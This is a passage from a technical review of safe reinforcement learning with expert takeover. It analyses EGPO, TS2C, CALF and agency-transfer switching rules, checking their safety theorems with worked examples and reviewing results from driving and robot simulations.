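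This bound is too loose to be of much use as a safety certificate. To guarantee at most 0.1 expected failures at $\gamma = 0.99$, engineers would need an expert that fails at most once in 110,000 steps, in every state. The bound is also a poor guide to choosing the threshold, since raising $\eta$ from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers it only from 11 to 10.2 unless $K'_\eta$ shrinks as well. Its main value is qualitative, in that it holds regardless of how well the learner has been trained and shrinks in proportion to the expert's own risk.

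### Testing the proof

The proof, which Peng and colleagues give in an appendix, compares the mixed system with the expert acting alone. Let $V_E(s)$ be the expert's expected discounted number of failures from state $s$. The argument has five steps:

1. A standard result, the performance difference lemma, writes $\hat V$ as the expert's own risk plus $\frac{1}{1-\gamma}$ times the average of $I(s,a) + \gamma V_E(s') - V_E(s)$ over the executed actions. This quantity is the extra risk of taking action $a$ once and then letting the expert continue.
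2. When the expert acts, the extra risk averages zero, so only the learner's accepted actions matter.
3. The expert gives every accepted action a density of at least $\eta$. The accepted actions that are unsafe can therefore cover a total size of at most $\epsilon/\eta$, or the expert would fail more often than assumed. This gives the term with $\eta$ in its denominator.
4. From the next state $s'$, the expert's future failures are at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This gives the term with $K'_\eta$.
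5. The remaining term, $-V_E(s)$, can only lower the risk, so the proof drops it.

Step 4 applies the assumption about the expert to a state that the learner brought about, which makes the assumption much stronger than it seems. If the learner's car reaches 10.2 m/s only 5 metres from a wall and needs 10.4 metres to stop, then at the last moment before impact every action leads to a crash, so the expert fails there with probability 1. One such state breaks the assumption for any $\epsilon$ below 1. The theorem therefore assumes that every state short of failure is recoverable.

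Engineers could restrict the assumption to states that the mixed system can reach. But they would have to show that accepted actions never lead to an unrecoverable state, which is the analysis the agreement rule was meant to avoid. Test drives by the expert alone can't show this, because they include few of the situations that a learner's mistakes create.

The proof also requires the learner's action density to be bounded, although the theorem doesn't state this condition. The learner's risk at a step is the integral of its action density over the unsafe actions. Step 3 replaces this integral with the size of the unsafe set, which is valid only if the density never exceeds 1.

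Otherwise the learner can fail at every step, as a small example shows. Suppose the action is a command between 0 and 1, and every command in one strip of width 0.01 causes a failure. The expert has a density of 0.1 inside the strip and about 1.009 outside it, so it fails with probability $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$, as assumed. With $\eta = 0.1$, the rule accepts every command. A learner that always chooses from the strip has a density of 100 there and fails at every step. Its discounted total is 100 failures, well above the theorem's 11.

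An ordinary learner easily violates the missing condition too. A normal distribution has a peak density above 1 whenever its standard deviation is below about 0.4, and 0.4 is a wide spread for a command between $-1$ and 1. A DDPG actor without exploration noise outputs a single action in each state, so its policy has no finite density.

If the learner's density is at most $M$, a shorter argument repairs the theorem and improves it. At any visited state, the learner's accepted actions add a failure probability of at most $M\epsilon/\eta$, and the expert's takeovers add at most $\epsilon$. Summing over all steps gives

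$$\hat V \le \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\left(1 + \frac{M}{\eta}\right).$$

With $M = 1$ and the other numbers unchanged, this gives 1.1 failures instead of 11. The published bound is larger because its derivation includes the expert's future failures at every step and then omits the term that would cancel most of them.

Xue, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guarded Policy Optimization with Imperfect Online Demonstrations*, cite as a disadvantage of agreement rules that the published bound is of order $1/(1-\gamma)^2$. At least when the learner's density is bounded, this disadvantage comes from the proof, not the rule, because the shorter argument gives a bound of order $1/(1-\gamma)$.

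*Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization* (Li, Peng and Zhou, 2022) reuses the proof for a human expert, replacing $\epsilon/\eta$ with the expert's rate of missed interventions. Its derivation drops the learner's density in the same place, and the last line mistakenly changes $\epsilon$ to $\epsilon^2$ in one term. With the numbers above, that term should be 9.9, but the printed formula gives 0.0099.

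### A stronger guarantee for finitely many actions

The agreement rule protects much better when there are finitely many actions and each has a predictable outcome. The expert fails whenever it chooses an unsafe action, so it can choose each one with probability at most $\epsilon$. Any threshold above $\epsilon$ therefore prevents the learner from taking unsafe actions.

Suppose accelerating would cause a collision, and the expert brakes with probability 0.95, coasts with probability 0.0495 and accelerates with probability 0.0005. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $\eta = 0.01$, the learner may brake or coast. With $\eta = 0.1$, the rule also forbids coasting, which is harmless.

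If the learner may act only when the expert would agree, only the expert's own mistakes remain. They add up to at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma) = 0.1$ failures, the same as for the expert alone. This bound still depends on the assumption about every state the learner reaches.

The same idea can also work in the example with the dangerous strip. If the designers divide the command's range into 100 intervals of 0.01, one of which is the strip, the expert chooses the strip with probability 0.001 and each of the others with probability 0.0101. A threshold of 0.005 then separates the strip from the other intervals. On a real machine, though, one interval may contain both safe and unsafe commands.

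The guarantee is weaker when outcomes are random. If an action fails 1% of the time, the expert can take it with probability 10% without violating the assumption, since $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.001$. The action is then allowed at $\eta = 0.1$, and a learner that always takes it fails ten times as often as the expert is allowed to. In general, the learner's failure probability per step is at most $\epsilon/\eta$, which gives a bound of 1 discounted failure here.

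### Training on steps that the expert controlled

EGPO trains a SAC learner on transitions from both policies. The expert's share comes from situations in which the learner proposed something else, so the critic has poor evidence about the learner's own action there. Peng and colleagues therefore apply a form of CQL to the set $D_E$ of transitions that the expert controlled. They add the loss

$$\beta\left(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_E,\, a \sim \pi_L}\left[Q(s,a)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D_E,\, a \sim \pi_E}\left[Q(s,a)\right]\right),$$

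with $\beta = 3$. If the critic gives the learner's action a value of 7 and the expert's a value of 5, the loss is $3 \times (7-5) = 6$. Gradient descent lowers the first value and raises the second. When the two policies agree completely, the averages cancel and the loss is zero.

### Why a learner provokes takeovers

If the expert takes over whenever the learner proposes a bad action, the learner has an incentive to propose bad actions. Suppose the expert earns a reward of 1 per step and the learner, driving acceptably, earns 0.8. At $\gamma = 0.9$, their returns are 10 and 8. If the learner proposes absurd actions at every step, the expert always drives and the combined system earns 10, but the learner would drive off the road without the expert.

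Li and colleagues attribute the problem to a mismatch in the critic, which estimates values for the learner and expert acting together instead of the learner alone. The replay buffer probably also contributes. Near the edge of the road, it holds the expert's successful recoveries but not what the learner's rejected actions would have led to. The critic can therefore overestimate the value of those actions and fail to penalise steering towards the edge.

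EGPO counters this by limiting how often the expert takes over. With the switch variable $b_t$, which is 1 when the expert acts, the training problem becomes

$$\max\ \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t r_t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\sum_t \gamma^t b_t \le C.$$

A second critic estimates how many future steps the expert will control, and the actor's loss includes this estimate multiplied by a penalty weight $\lambda$. In the example, each expert-controlled step incurs a penalty of $\lambda$, so permanent takeover has a value of $10 - 10\lambda$ and is no longer advantageous once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2.

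The usual way to set $\lambda$ is to raise it a little after every iteration in which takeovers exceed the limit. It then responds late, and stays high after the problem has gone. EGPO uses a PID controller, a standard device in engineering that also reacts to the present excess and to its rate of change:

$$\lambda = K_p\,\delta_i + K_i\sum_{j \le i}\delta_j + K_d\,(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}).$$

Here $\delta_i$ is the average number of expert-controlled steps per episode in iteration $i$, minus the limit $C$. The experiments used $C = 20$, $K_p = 5$, $K_i = 0.01$ and $K_d = 0.1$. If the average is 60 in the first iteration and 50 in the second, the excess falls from 40 to 30, and $\lambda = 150 + 0.7 - 1 = 149.7$. Almost all of $\lambda$ comes from the current excess, so $\lambda$ drops quickly once the learner needs less help.

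Training failed without the penalty. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, the expert had to take over extremely often, and the trained learner drove straight towards the edge of the road, with a success rate of zero. Li and colleagues saw the same behaviour with a human expert, though in a single run. In *HAIM-DRL* (2024), a later driving method with human takeovers, the success rate without the penalty was 2%.

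The form of the penalty matters too. Li and colleagues first applied a constant penalty whenever the person took over, and the learner ended up standing still at the starting point. People also react late, so the penalty may fall on an action that was already correcting the mistake. They therefore made the penalty depend on the angle between the learner's action vector and the person's. It is 0 if the vectors point in the same direction and 2 if they point in opposite directions, and it applies only at the first step of each takeover.

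### Results in the driving simulator

Peng and colleagues tested EGPO in MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road networks with traffic, cones and broken-down vehicles. The learner controlled steering, acceleration and braking. It earned reward for progress along the route and 20 points for arriving, and each collision counted as a cost of 1. The researchers trained on 100 scenes, tested on 50 others, and ran every method with five random seeds. Training lasted about 200,000 steps, or 11 hours of driving.

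The expert was a policy trained with a constrained version of PPO, very large batches and extra penalties for dangerous driving. The table gives average results on the test scenes, where each trained learner drove without the expert. SAC with a cost limit had no access to the expert, while the cloning, DAgger and CQL learners trained on 250,000 steps of the expert's driving.

| Method | Cost per episode | Success rate |
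|---|---|---|
| Expert | 1.26 | 0.86 |
| EGPO | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| CQL on expert data | 0.24 | 0.72 |
| DAgger | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| SAC with a cost limit | 2.21 | 0.65 |
| Behavioural cloning | 0.13 | 0.57 |

EGPO matched the expert's success rate with fewer than half the collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely between runs (standard deviations of 0.35 for EGPO and 0.57 for the expert). The cloned policy collided least, partly because it averaged 15 km/h, compared with 27.5 km/h for EGPO.

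During training, the cost stayed close to zero and below that of the expert driving alone. Theorem 1 can't explain this, since its bound is never lower than the expert's. One possible reason is that the switch blocks the learner's improbable actions but not the expert's. The expert samples its commands at random and occasionally draws a bad one, so letting the filtered learner take more of the steps could avoid some of these mistakes.

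The expert's record also shows that the experiments are far from the theorem's example. The expert averaged 1.26 collisions per episode, and episodes lasted at most 1,500 steps, so its average rate was at least 0.08% per step. The assumption concerns the worst state, where the rate must be higher than the average, so $\epsilon = 0.001$ would be optimistic for this expert.

### Which parts of EGPO matter

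In the ablations, Peng and colleagues changed one component at a time and tested the finished learners.

| Version | Cost per episode | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full EGPO | 0.56 | 0.85 |
| Hand-written distance rule as the switch | 0.91 | 0.57 |
| No penalty on takeovers | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Penalty without the PID controller | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| No CQL term | 0.43 | 0.80 |
| No reward from the environment | 0.26 | 0.79 |

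The distance rule gave the expert control when the car came too close to another vehicle or the edge of the road. Peng and colleagues attribute its poor result to the difficulty of writing rules for every dangerous situation. That explanation is reasonable, but the comparison covers only one hand-written rule, and a rule based on stopping distances might perform differently. The comparison also measures only the finished learner, so it doesn't show that such rules protect the car less well during training.

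The evidence for the CQL term is weaker than the evidence for the takeover penalty. Without CQL, the success rate fell by only 5 percentage points, less than the variation between runs, and the cost was slightly lower. More surprisingly, the version without reward learned only from the expert's takeovers and still reached a 79% success rate, so in this task agreement with the expert supplied most of what the learner needed.

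Performance fell as the threshold $\eta$ rose above 0.05, because the learner had less freedom to explore. At $\eta = 1$, the expert collected all the data, and the penalty weight grew so large that it damaged training. At $\eta = 0$, the expert never acted and EGPO reduced to ordinary SAC. The threshold therefore had to stay low in practice, although a high one is better under the theorem.

Peng and colleagues also ran a small trial in which a human expert supervised training on a single map and took over by pressing a paddle on the steering wheel. The learner succeeded in 90% of its test drives after 15,000 steps, while SAC with a cost limit reached 94% after 185,000. Total training cost was about 6 with the human and 452 for SAC, a 74-fold difference. Because the human-supervised run had about one-twelfth as many steps, its cost per step was only about six times lower. The trial did not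 test the agreement rule itself, because the person decided when to take over and no one computed the probability of an action.

### When the expert is mediocre

A rule based on agreement treats every action the expert would not take as a mistake, even when the learner has found something better. Xue and colleagues give the example of a slow car ahead. The learner tries to overtake, but the expert would follow, so the expert takes control each time the learner pulls out. The buffer then contains no successful overtaking for the learner to learn from.

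Peng and colleagues had already tried two weaker experts, taken from earlier stages of the expert's training, with success rates of 60% and 30%. Both led to more collisions during training and a lower return for the learner. Peng and colleagues suspect that a poor expert intervenes erratically and confuses exploration. The increase in collisions agrees with the theorem's dependence on $\epsilon$ but doesn't test the size of the bound.

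Xue and colleagues, including several of EGPO's creators, repeated the comparison with experts of high, medium and low quality. With the two weaker experts, the EGPO learner's performance stayed near the expert's level. The expert also kept taking over often late in training, because a learner that drives differently from the expert keeps triggering the switch. Outside driving, EGPO balanced a pendulum better than the other tested methods but struggled with a hopping robot and a walking robot.

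They also prove a bound on how far the mixed system's return can rise above or fall below the expert's. This bound is weaker evidence for a ceiling than the experiments are, because it rules out very little unless the two policies are almost identical. It contains the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, which is 10,000 at $\gamma = 0.99$, while the return cannot exceed 100 if the reward is at most 1 per step.

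An agreement rule also needs an expert in the same task the learner is learning. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) contrasts this with a guide that covers only safety and can serve learners with different rewards. EGPO's expert in MetaDrive already completed 86% of its drives. It could also output the probability of any action, which people and most hand-built controllers can't do.

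### How researchers use the rule now

The rule is now used mainly in simulation, in place of human supervision. In *Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots*, Peng, Liu and Zhou (2025) used it in MetaDrive with a threshold of 0.05 and an expert that succeeded in about 80% of its drives. On the real robots, a person decided when to take over.

In other recent driving studies, predicted or measured danger triggers the takeover. In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (2025), the simulated expert takes over for ten steps if the learner is predicted to crash, leave the road or drive too slowly. The learner may therefore overtake where the expert would have followed, if no danger is predicted.

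*Safety-Regulated Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Teacher Guidance* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a cost based on the time gap to nearby vehicles. With a required gap of 2 seconds, a car at 20 m/s should keep 40 metres away, and a distance of 30 metres gives a cost of 0.25. The threshold for a takeover adapts to the learner's recent safety record, so the expert intervenes less as the learner improves. The method reduces help because frequent intervention can leave the learner dependent on the expert, which is similar to the reason for EGPO's penalty.

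## What follows if value estimates decide who acts?

Unlike EGPO's agreement rule, a rule that compares expected returns lets the learner deviate from the expert as long as the deviation lowers the expected return only slightly. The learner can then outperform a mediocre expert, but the protection depends on value estimates that may be wrong.

### TS2C compares expected returns

Xue and colleagues designed Teacher-Student Shared Control (TS2C) for experts of any quality. Let $Q^E(s,a)$ be the expected return if the system takes action $a$ once and the expert controls every later step, and let $V^E(s)$ be the expected return if the expert controls every step. The switching rule is

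$$b_t = 1 \quad \text{if} \quad V^E(s_t) - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_L}\left[Q^E(s_t, a)\right] > \varepsilon.$$

The expert takes over only if the learner's next action would reduce the return by more than $\varepsilon$ on average. SAILR, a 2021 method, uses a similar advantage test.

In the example of the slow car ahead, suppose that $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and following is worth 40. If overtaking is worth 46, the learner may overtake. If the learner tries to steer onto the verge, which is worth 30, the expert takes over because the difference of 10 is more than $\varepsilon$.

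The rule averages over the learner's possible actions, so it can allow a rare dangerous one. Suppose the learner has a 95% chance of choosing an action worth 42 and a 5% chance of choosing one that causes a crash, worth 0. The average is 39.9, which is 0.1 below the expert's 40, so the learner keeps control despite the 5% chance of a crash at that step. EGPO's rule instead checks the action the learner has drawn.

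TS2C has to estimate $Q^E$ because its exact value is unknown. Before the learner acts, the expert drives for 50,000 steps with random noise added to its actions, and no rule filters these noisy actions. Ten value networks train on the resulting data and then stay fixed. The expert takes over if the average of the ten estimated differences exceeds a fixed threshold of 1.2, or if the variance of the networks' estimates for the learner's action exceeds a fixed threshold of 2.5, a sign that the car is in an unfamiliar situation.

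### Bounds on return and cost

Xue and colleagues prove that the mixed system's expected return $J(\beta)$ cannot fall far below the expert's:

$$J(\beta) \ge J(\pi_E) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

As in EGPO's proof, the performance difference lemma shows that only the learner's actions contribute to the loss. They lose at most $\varepsilon$ per step, or $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ in total. The paper's main text multiplies this loss by one minus the expert's share of control, where the share is weighted by how much the two policies differ. The proof supports only an unweighted share, and the appendix states the bound without the factor.

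With TS2C's settings, $\varepsilon = 1.2$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows a loss of 120, six times the bonus of 20 for reaching the destination in the driving experiments. The bound also assumes exact values, which ten networks trained on 50,000 steps do not provide.

To cover safety, Xue and colleagues subtract a cost $c$ from the reward, giving $r - \eta c$, and apply the same rule to the combined return. If $C$ is the expected discounted cost, the bound becomes

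$$C(\beta) \le C(\pi_E) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\eta(1-\gamma)} + \frac{J(\beta) - J(\pi_E)}{\eta}.$$

The last term allows more accidents if the system also earns more reward. Suppose the expert's cost is 1 and the mixed system earns 30 more than the expert. With the settings above, the bound is 16 at $\eta = 10$ and 1.15 at $\eta = 1{,}000$. A large $\eta$ gives much better protection, but the expert then takes over for smaller risks.

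Xue and colleagues' safety bound starts from the expert's cost, so it is useless if the expert is reckless, although they describe the guarantee as unaffected by the expert's performance. The update formula for the value networks also contains only the ordinary reward, so the cost bound applies only if designers add the cost term.

### Results with weak experts

Xue and colleagues tested TS2C in the MetaDrive driving simulator with three experts taken from different stages of PPO training. Over four random seeds, the learner converged within 200,000 steps with each expert and outperformed the weaker ones. It had fewer combined collisions and lane departures during training than with EGPO or with Importance Advising, in which the expert takes over wherever the values of different actions vary widely.

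The expert's share of control fell quickly once the learner started to drive. The researchers had chosen the limits to keep that share below 5% on average, and had deducted 1 from the learner's reward on the step before each takeover.

TS2C also worked with experts trained by SAC and by behavioural cloning, whereas EGPO did very badly with the SAC expert. Xue and colleagues explain that this expert's actions vary less, so it gives a low probability to almost anything the learner proposes. TS2C avoids the problem because it never uses the expert's probabilities.

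In the ablations, the deduction for takeovers and the use of several value networks both mattered, but changing the variance limit made little difference. There is therefore little evidence that the test for unfamiliar states protected the car. TS2C also needs a reward signal, which EGPO does not need.

### The critic as a Lyapunov function

A rule based on value estimates does not always need them to be accurate. One research group has developed a series of methods whose main theorem holds even if the critic is wrong. The methods start from a *Lyapunov function*, a quantity that, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, keeps decreasing until the system comes to rest at its goal.

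*A framework for online, stabilizing reinforcement learning* (2022) introduced the name Critic as a Lyapunov Function (CALF) for the idea of making a learned critic decrease in the same way. Osinenko, Yaremenko and colleagues (2024), in *Critic as Lyapunov function (CALF)*, added an expert. Their critic estimates future cost, so it should fall as the system approaches the goal. At each step, the algorithm looks for new critic weights that satisfy two conditions:

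1. The critic's value is at least $\bar\nu$ below the last accepted value.
2. The value lies between a lower and an upper limit, both of which grow with the distance from the goal.

If such weights exist, the algorithm accepts them and the learner stays in control. Otherwise, it keeps the old weights and the expert acts. The expert must be a stabiliser, meaning it brings the system to the goal from any starting state.

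If the first accepted value is 100 and $\bar\nu = 1$, the critic can succeed at most 99 more times before its value would reach zero. After that, only the expert acts, and it brings the system to the goal. This limit also rules out endless switching between the two controllers, which can cause instability even when each is stable on its own.

Osinenko and colleagues tested CALF on a simulated wheeled robot that had to reach a target within 30 seconds. A patch of ground on the way slowed the robot to 1 cm per second, and the expert ignored it. Over 25 random seeds, CALF always reached the target. In the best episode of each run, it drove around the patch and had a lower cost than the expert. SARSA without the expert or the two conditions never reached the target.

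The next method builds on two further papers. *A novel agent with formal goal-reaching guarantees* (2024) extends the theorem to environments with random transitions. *An agent design with goal reaching guarantees for enhancement of learning* (2024) sometimes lets the learner act even when the critic fails the test, and stops doing so if the system strays too far.

### The agency-transfer rule

Bolychev, Malaniya and colleagues (2026), in *An Agency-Transferring Model-Free Policy Enhancement Technique*, simplify the design by changing only the choice of who acts. An ordinary algorithm such as TD3 or SAC trains the learner and critic without extra conditions. The expert, which they call the baseline, gradually loses control and has none at the end of training.

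Let $t$ count the steps since the start of the episode, and let $Q^\dagger_t$ be the best value recorded so far in that episode. The learner acts if

$$Q(s_t, a^L_t) \ge Q^\dagger_t + \nu \quad \text{or} \quad U_t \le p\,\lambda^{t},$$

where $U_t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Otherwise, the expert acts. When the learner's value passes the first test, it becomes the new record. The table follows five steps with $\nu = 0.5$, $p = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.5$.

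| Step | Record | Learner's value | Chance $p\lambda^t$ | Random number | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | $-10.0$ | 0.80 | 0.90 | Learner (new record) |
| 1 | $-10.0$ | $-9.8$ | 0.40 | 0.70 | Expert |
| 2 | $-10.0$ | $-9.0$ | 0.20 | 0.60 | Learner (new record) |
| 3 | $-9.0$ | $-9.2$ | 0.10 | 0.05 | Learner (by chance) |
| 4 | $-9.0$ | $-9.1$ | 0.05 | 0.60 | Expert |

Unlike TS2C, this rule never compares the learner's action with the expert's. If the expert has brought the system close to the goal, almost any action there may exceed the record. With a record of $-8$, the rule lets the learner take an action worth $-5$ even if the expert's is worth $-2$.

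The learner also has the most control at the start of each episode. It always takes the first action, because no record exists yet. With the values used in one of the experiments, $p = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.995$, chance alone gives the learner an average of 63 of the first 100 steps, even when its network is untrained.

Between episodes, the algorithm raises $p$ and $\lambda$ so that the learner's minimum expected number of steps grows linearly. When both reach 1, the learner always acts.

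### Why the expert finally takes over

Theorem 1 states that, before this point, the mixed system reaches the goal as reliably as the expert does. It makes three assumptions about an episode that never ends:

1. The critic's output never exceeds some number $\bar Q$. Designers can ensure this by clipping the output.
2. The factor $\lambda$ is below 1.
3. From every state, the expert brings the system to the goal and keeps it there with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$.

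The proof counts the learner's actions:

1. The learner acts only if it beats the record by $\nu$ or if the random draw favours it.
2. The first action sets a finite record, $Q^\dagger_1$. Each later success raises the record by at least $\nu$, and the record cannot exceed $\bar Q$. The value test can therefore succeed at most $(\bar Q - Q^\dagger_1)/\nu + 1$ times.
3. The expected number of favourable draws is

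$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} p\lambda^t = \frac{p}{1-\lambda}.$$

Because this sum is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma shows that, with probability 1, only finitely many draws favour the learner. The learner acts only finitely many times, so after some step only the expert acts. By the third assumption, the expert then brings the system to the goal.

The critic doesn't have to be accurate for this argument to hold. It could even have random weights, as long as its output has an upper limit. The theorem holds because the learner eventually stops acting, and it doesn't show whether the learner's actions were good.

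Bolychev and colleagues used two simulated tasks. For an underwater vehicle, they started with $p = 0.8$ and $\lambda = 0.995$, so the expected number of favourable draws is $0.8/0.005 = 160$. For a treasure-collecting robot, they used $p = 0.9$ and $\lambda = 0.96$, which gives $0.9/0.04 = 22.5$. At the simulators' step lengths, these draws cover about 3.2 and 1.1 seconds of control.

The limit on the value test is much looser. Rewards in the underwater task are never positive, so $\bar Q = 0$. If the first record is $-50$ and $\nu = 0.01$, as in the experiments, the test can succeed 5,001 times, but an episode has only 1,500 steps. A critic whose estimates rise by just 15 over the episode could give the learner control throughout.

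### What the theorem leaves out

The third assumption is stronger than it looks, because an expert that meets it for any $\varepsilon$ below 1 must eventually succeed with probability 1. Suppose the expert succeeds with probability at least 95% from every state. A run that has not yet settled at the goal is still in some state, where the probability is again at least 95%, so the system cannot keep missing the goal forever.

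The assumption that the expert can reach the goal from every state fails when harm can be irreversible. For example, the expert cannot reach the goal after a crash that disables the robot. Every state must be recoverable because the agency-transfer rule, unlike a strict switching condition, does not keep the system inside a chosen set of states.

The theorem also doesn't address safety, since a vehicle can pass through a forbidden area on its way to the goal without affecting the result. Bolychev and colleagues say that their method does not guarantee constraint satisfaction. They call Theorem 1 an interpretation of their results and write that it "should not be read as any kind of guarantee".

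One reason for this caution is that real episodes end. As a rule of thumb, they recommend making an episode clearly longer than the expert's usual time to the goal plus $p/(1-\lambda)$ steps, which becomes impossible as $\lambda$ approaches 1. Halfway to the expert's removal, the schedule gives the learner at least 830 of the underwater vehicle's 1,500 steps on average, and the episode ends long before the expert would take permanent control.

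### How long it takes, and what happens without the expert

Theorem 2 adds limits on distance and time, but for a modified rule that the experiments did not use. Under this rule, a favourable draw counts only if the critic's value is at least as high as at the start of the episode. The critic's value must also stay between two limits that depend on the state, and the expert must approach the goal at a known rate. For example, an expert might guarantee a distance from the goal of at most $3d\,e^{-0.1t}$ after $t$ steps from a starting distance $d$. Starting 2 metres away, it would always stay within 6 metres of the goal and be within 0.3 metres after 30 steps.

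Under these conditions, the theorem states that the system stays within some finite distance $\delta$ of the goal, and that it stays within any chosen smaller distance $d^*$ after a time

$$T = (\tau + T^{\text{rel}})\,\tau^b,$$

each with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Here $\tau$ limits the number of new records, $T^{\text{rel}}$ is the step after which no draw favours the learner, and $\tau^b$ is the time the expert needs after an interruption. The distribution of $T^{\text{rel}}$ is

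$$P(T^{\text{rel}} \le t) = \prod_{k=t}^{\infty}\left(1 - p\lambda^k\right).$$

With the underwater vehicle's initial settings, this probability reaches 95% only at about 1,600 steps, after the episode has ended. If $\tau = 5{,}001$ and the expert needs 300 steps, $T$ is about 2 million steps, or 11 hours for a vehicle whose episodes last 30 seconds.

The theorem's stated probability is also flawed, because the proof applies the expert's success rate only once, although the expert starts again after every interruption. The risk of straying too far can accumulate over many starts, so the stated probability is justified in general only if $\varepsilon = 0$.

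Theorem 3 concerns the learner acting alone. Suppose the mixed system settles within $d^*$ of the goal with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. Let $\Delta$ be an upper limit on the expected greatest distance between its path and the path of the learner alone from the same starting state. Then, for any $\delta > 0$,

$$P(\text{the learner settles within } d^* + \delta) \ge 1 - \varepsilon - \frac{\Delta}{\delta}.$$

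If the paths never separate by more than $\delta$, the learner ends up at most $\delta$ farther from the goal than the mixed system. By Markov's inequality, the probability of a greater separation is at most $\Delta/\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\Delta = 0.02$ and $\delta = 0.2$, the learner succeeds with probability at least 89%. If $\Delta$ is 0.2 instead, the bound is below zero and gives no information.

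Bolychev and colleagues estimate $\Delta$ from independent runs of the two systems, which works best when the environment is predictable. In the robot task, the state includes the position of a treasure that moves at random, so even two runs of the same policy would be far apart. They report the estimate only for the underwater vehicle.

### Experiments on two tasks

The underwater vehicle had to reach a target at the surface and lost 5 points for every step inside a contaminated zone. Its expert, a pair of standard feedback controllers, always reached the target but often drove through the zone. The robot moved at a constant speed and had to collect a moving treasure before going to its goal. Its expert steered straight for the goal and came across the treasure only by chance.

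Each method trained for 3 million steps with ten random seeds. The agency-transfer method removed the expert at 2.7 million steps, and the table gives average results for the remaining 300,000. The last column is the average of the robot's two success rates. Residual learning, the main alternative, adds a learned correction to the expert's action, so it still needs the expert after training.

| Method | Vehicle: goal reached | Vehicle: deepest intrusion | Robot: goal reached | Robot: treasure collected | Robot: average |
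|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency transfer (TD3) | 99.15% | 0.010 | 94.11% | 99.78% | 96.9% |
| Residual TD3 | 95.60% | 0.021 | 76.15% | 99.27% | 87.7% |
| TD3 | 76.35% | 0.015 | 31.69% | 99.89% | 65.8% |
| Agency transfer (SAC) | 99.45% | 0.005 | 85.05% | 99.56% | 92.3% |
| Residual SAC | 99.10% | 0.012 | 66.62% | 98.86% | 82.7% |
| SAC | 90.25% | 0.007 | 11.04% | 99.78% | 55.4% |
| Expert | 100% | 0.54 | 100% | 17.30% | 58.7% |

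The agency-transfer learners performed much better than their experts on the whole task, and reached the goal more often than the other learners. Their advantage over residual learning was large for the robot but negligible for the vehicle with SAC. The robot's average score can be misleading, because SAC and the expert score almost the same for opposite reasons. SAC completed both parts of the task in at most 11% of episodes, whereas the agency-transfer learner with TD3 did so in at least 93.9%.

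The finished learners still reached the goal less reliably than the experts. The TD3 learner missed it in almost 6% of the robot's episodes, while the expert never missed it. If missing the goal were dangerous, removing the expert would have made the system less safe.

During training, the agency-transfer method had the highest goal-reaching rate from the start in both tasks, though the rate fell slightly as the expert's influence disappeared. Bolychev and colleagues do not report how often the vehicle entered the contaminated zone during training. The expert often drove through the zone itself, so giving it more control would not have kept the vehicle out. The training results are therefore evidence of competence, but they are evidence of safety only in tasks where the main concern is failing to reach the goal.

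### Which parts of the method matter

Bolychev and colleagues turned off the value test by setting $\nu = \infty$, so only the random draws could give the learner control. The method still worked, but returns were lower or at best similar, and the robot's expert acted much more often. So the value test helps the learner take control sooner. In the proof it has the opposite role, because each extra success delays the expert's final takeover.

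Removing the expert earlier reduced the vehicle's goal-reaching rate. Giving the learner more control at the start, with $p = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.9995$, lowered returns. Under those settings, the draws alone give the learner control for about 70% of the vehicle's first episode, compared with 11% under the normal settings.

When the researchers gave the robot the vehicle's settings instead of its usual ones, $p/(1-\lambda)$ rose from 22.5 to 160 and the robot reached the goal less often. The expert needs only about 107 steps to drive the 0.8 metres to the goal, and in that time the draws give the learner an average of 66 steps instead of 22.

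### Keeping the expert, or doing without one

The group has also applied the idea to policies that are already trained. *A universal policy wrapper with guarantees* (2025) describes CALF-Wrapper, which uses value estimates to switch during use between a trained policy and a fallback controller that can reach the goal. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) extends the analysis to fallback controllers with a different goal-reaching property and notes that the critics of DDPG, TD3 and SAC can supply the value estimates.

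Osinenko (2026), in *Continuous-Time Critic as a Lyapunov Function*, replaces the expert with a known model of the system. The method continuously adjusts the critic so that the critic's value keeps falling. In a simulated cart-pole task, the finished controller passed the stability checks from all 600 tested starting states. But the theorem holds only while a suitable adjustment exists, and Osinenko gives an example where none exists, even though another setting of the same critic would stabilise the system. In the 2024 version of CALF, the expert would take over at that point.

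## What guarantee remains when the switching rule is learned?

A strict switching condition rules out failure because every action it accepts leads only to recoverable states. A trained classifier or a safety critic (a network that estimates the probability of failure) can replace this condition, but either will sometimes accept an action from which the expert cannot recover. The safety guarantee then depends on how accurate the classifier or critic is in the states the learner will visit.

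### How the proof changes

The induction behind the recoverability theorem uses one fact about the learner: whenever it acts, every possible next state lies in the recoverable set $R$. Let an unsafe proposal be one that could lead out of $R$, and a miss an unsafe proposal that the test accepts. Until the first miss, the system stays in $R$ and the induction works as before. Over $T$ steps, therefore,

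$$P(\text{failure}) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} P(\text{unsafe proposal at step } t)\; P(\text{test accepts it} \mid \text{unsafe}).$$

If 2% of proposals are unsafe and the test misses 1% of those, the bound is 0.0002 per step, or 20% over 1,000 steps. The 2% and 1% are rates over the states that the learner and expert reach together during training. An error rate measured on other examples is relevant only if those examples resemble what the learner will do next.

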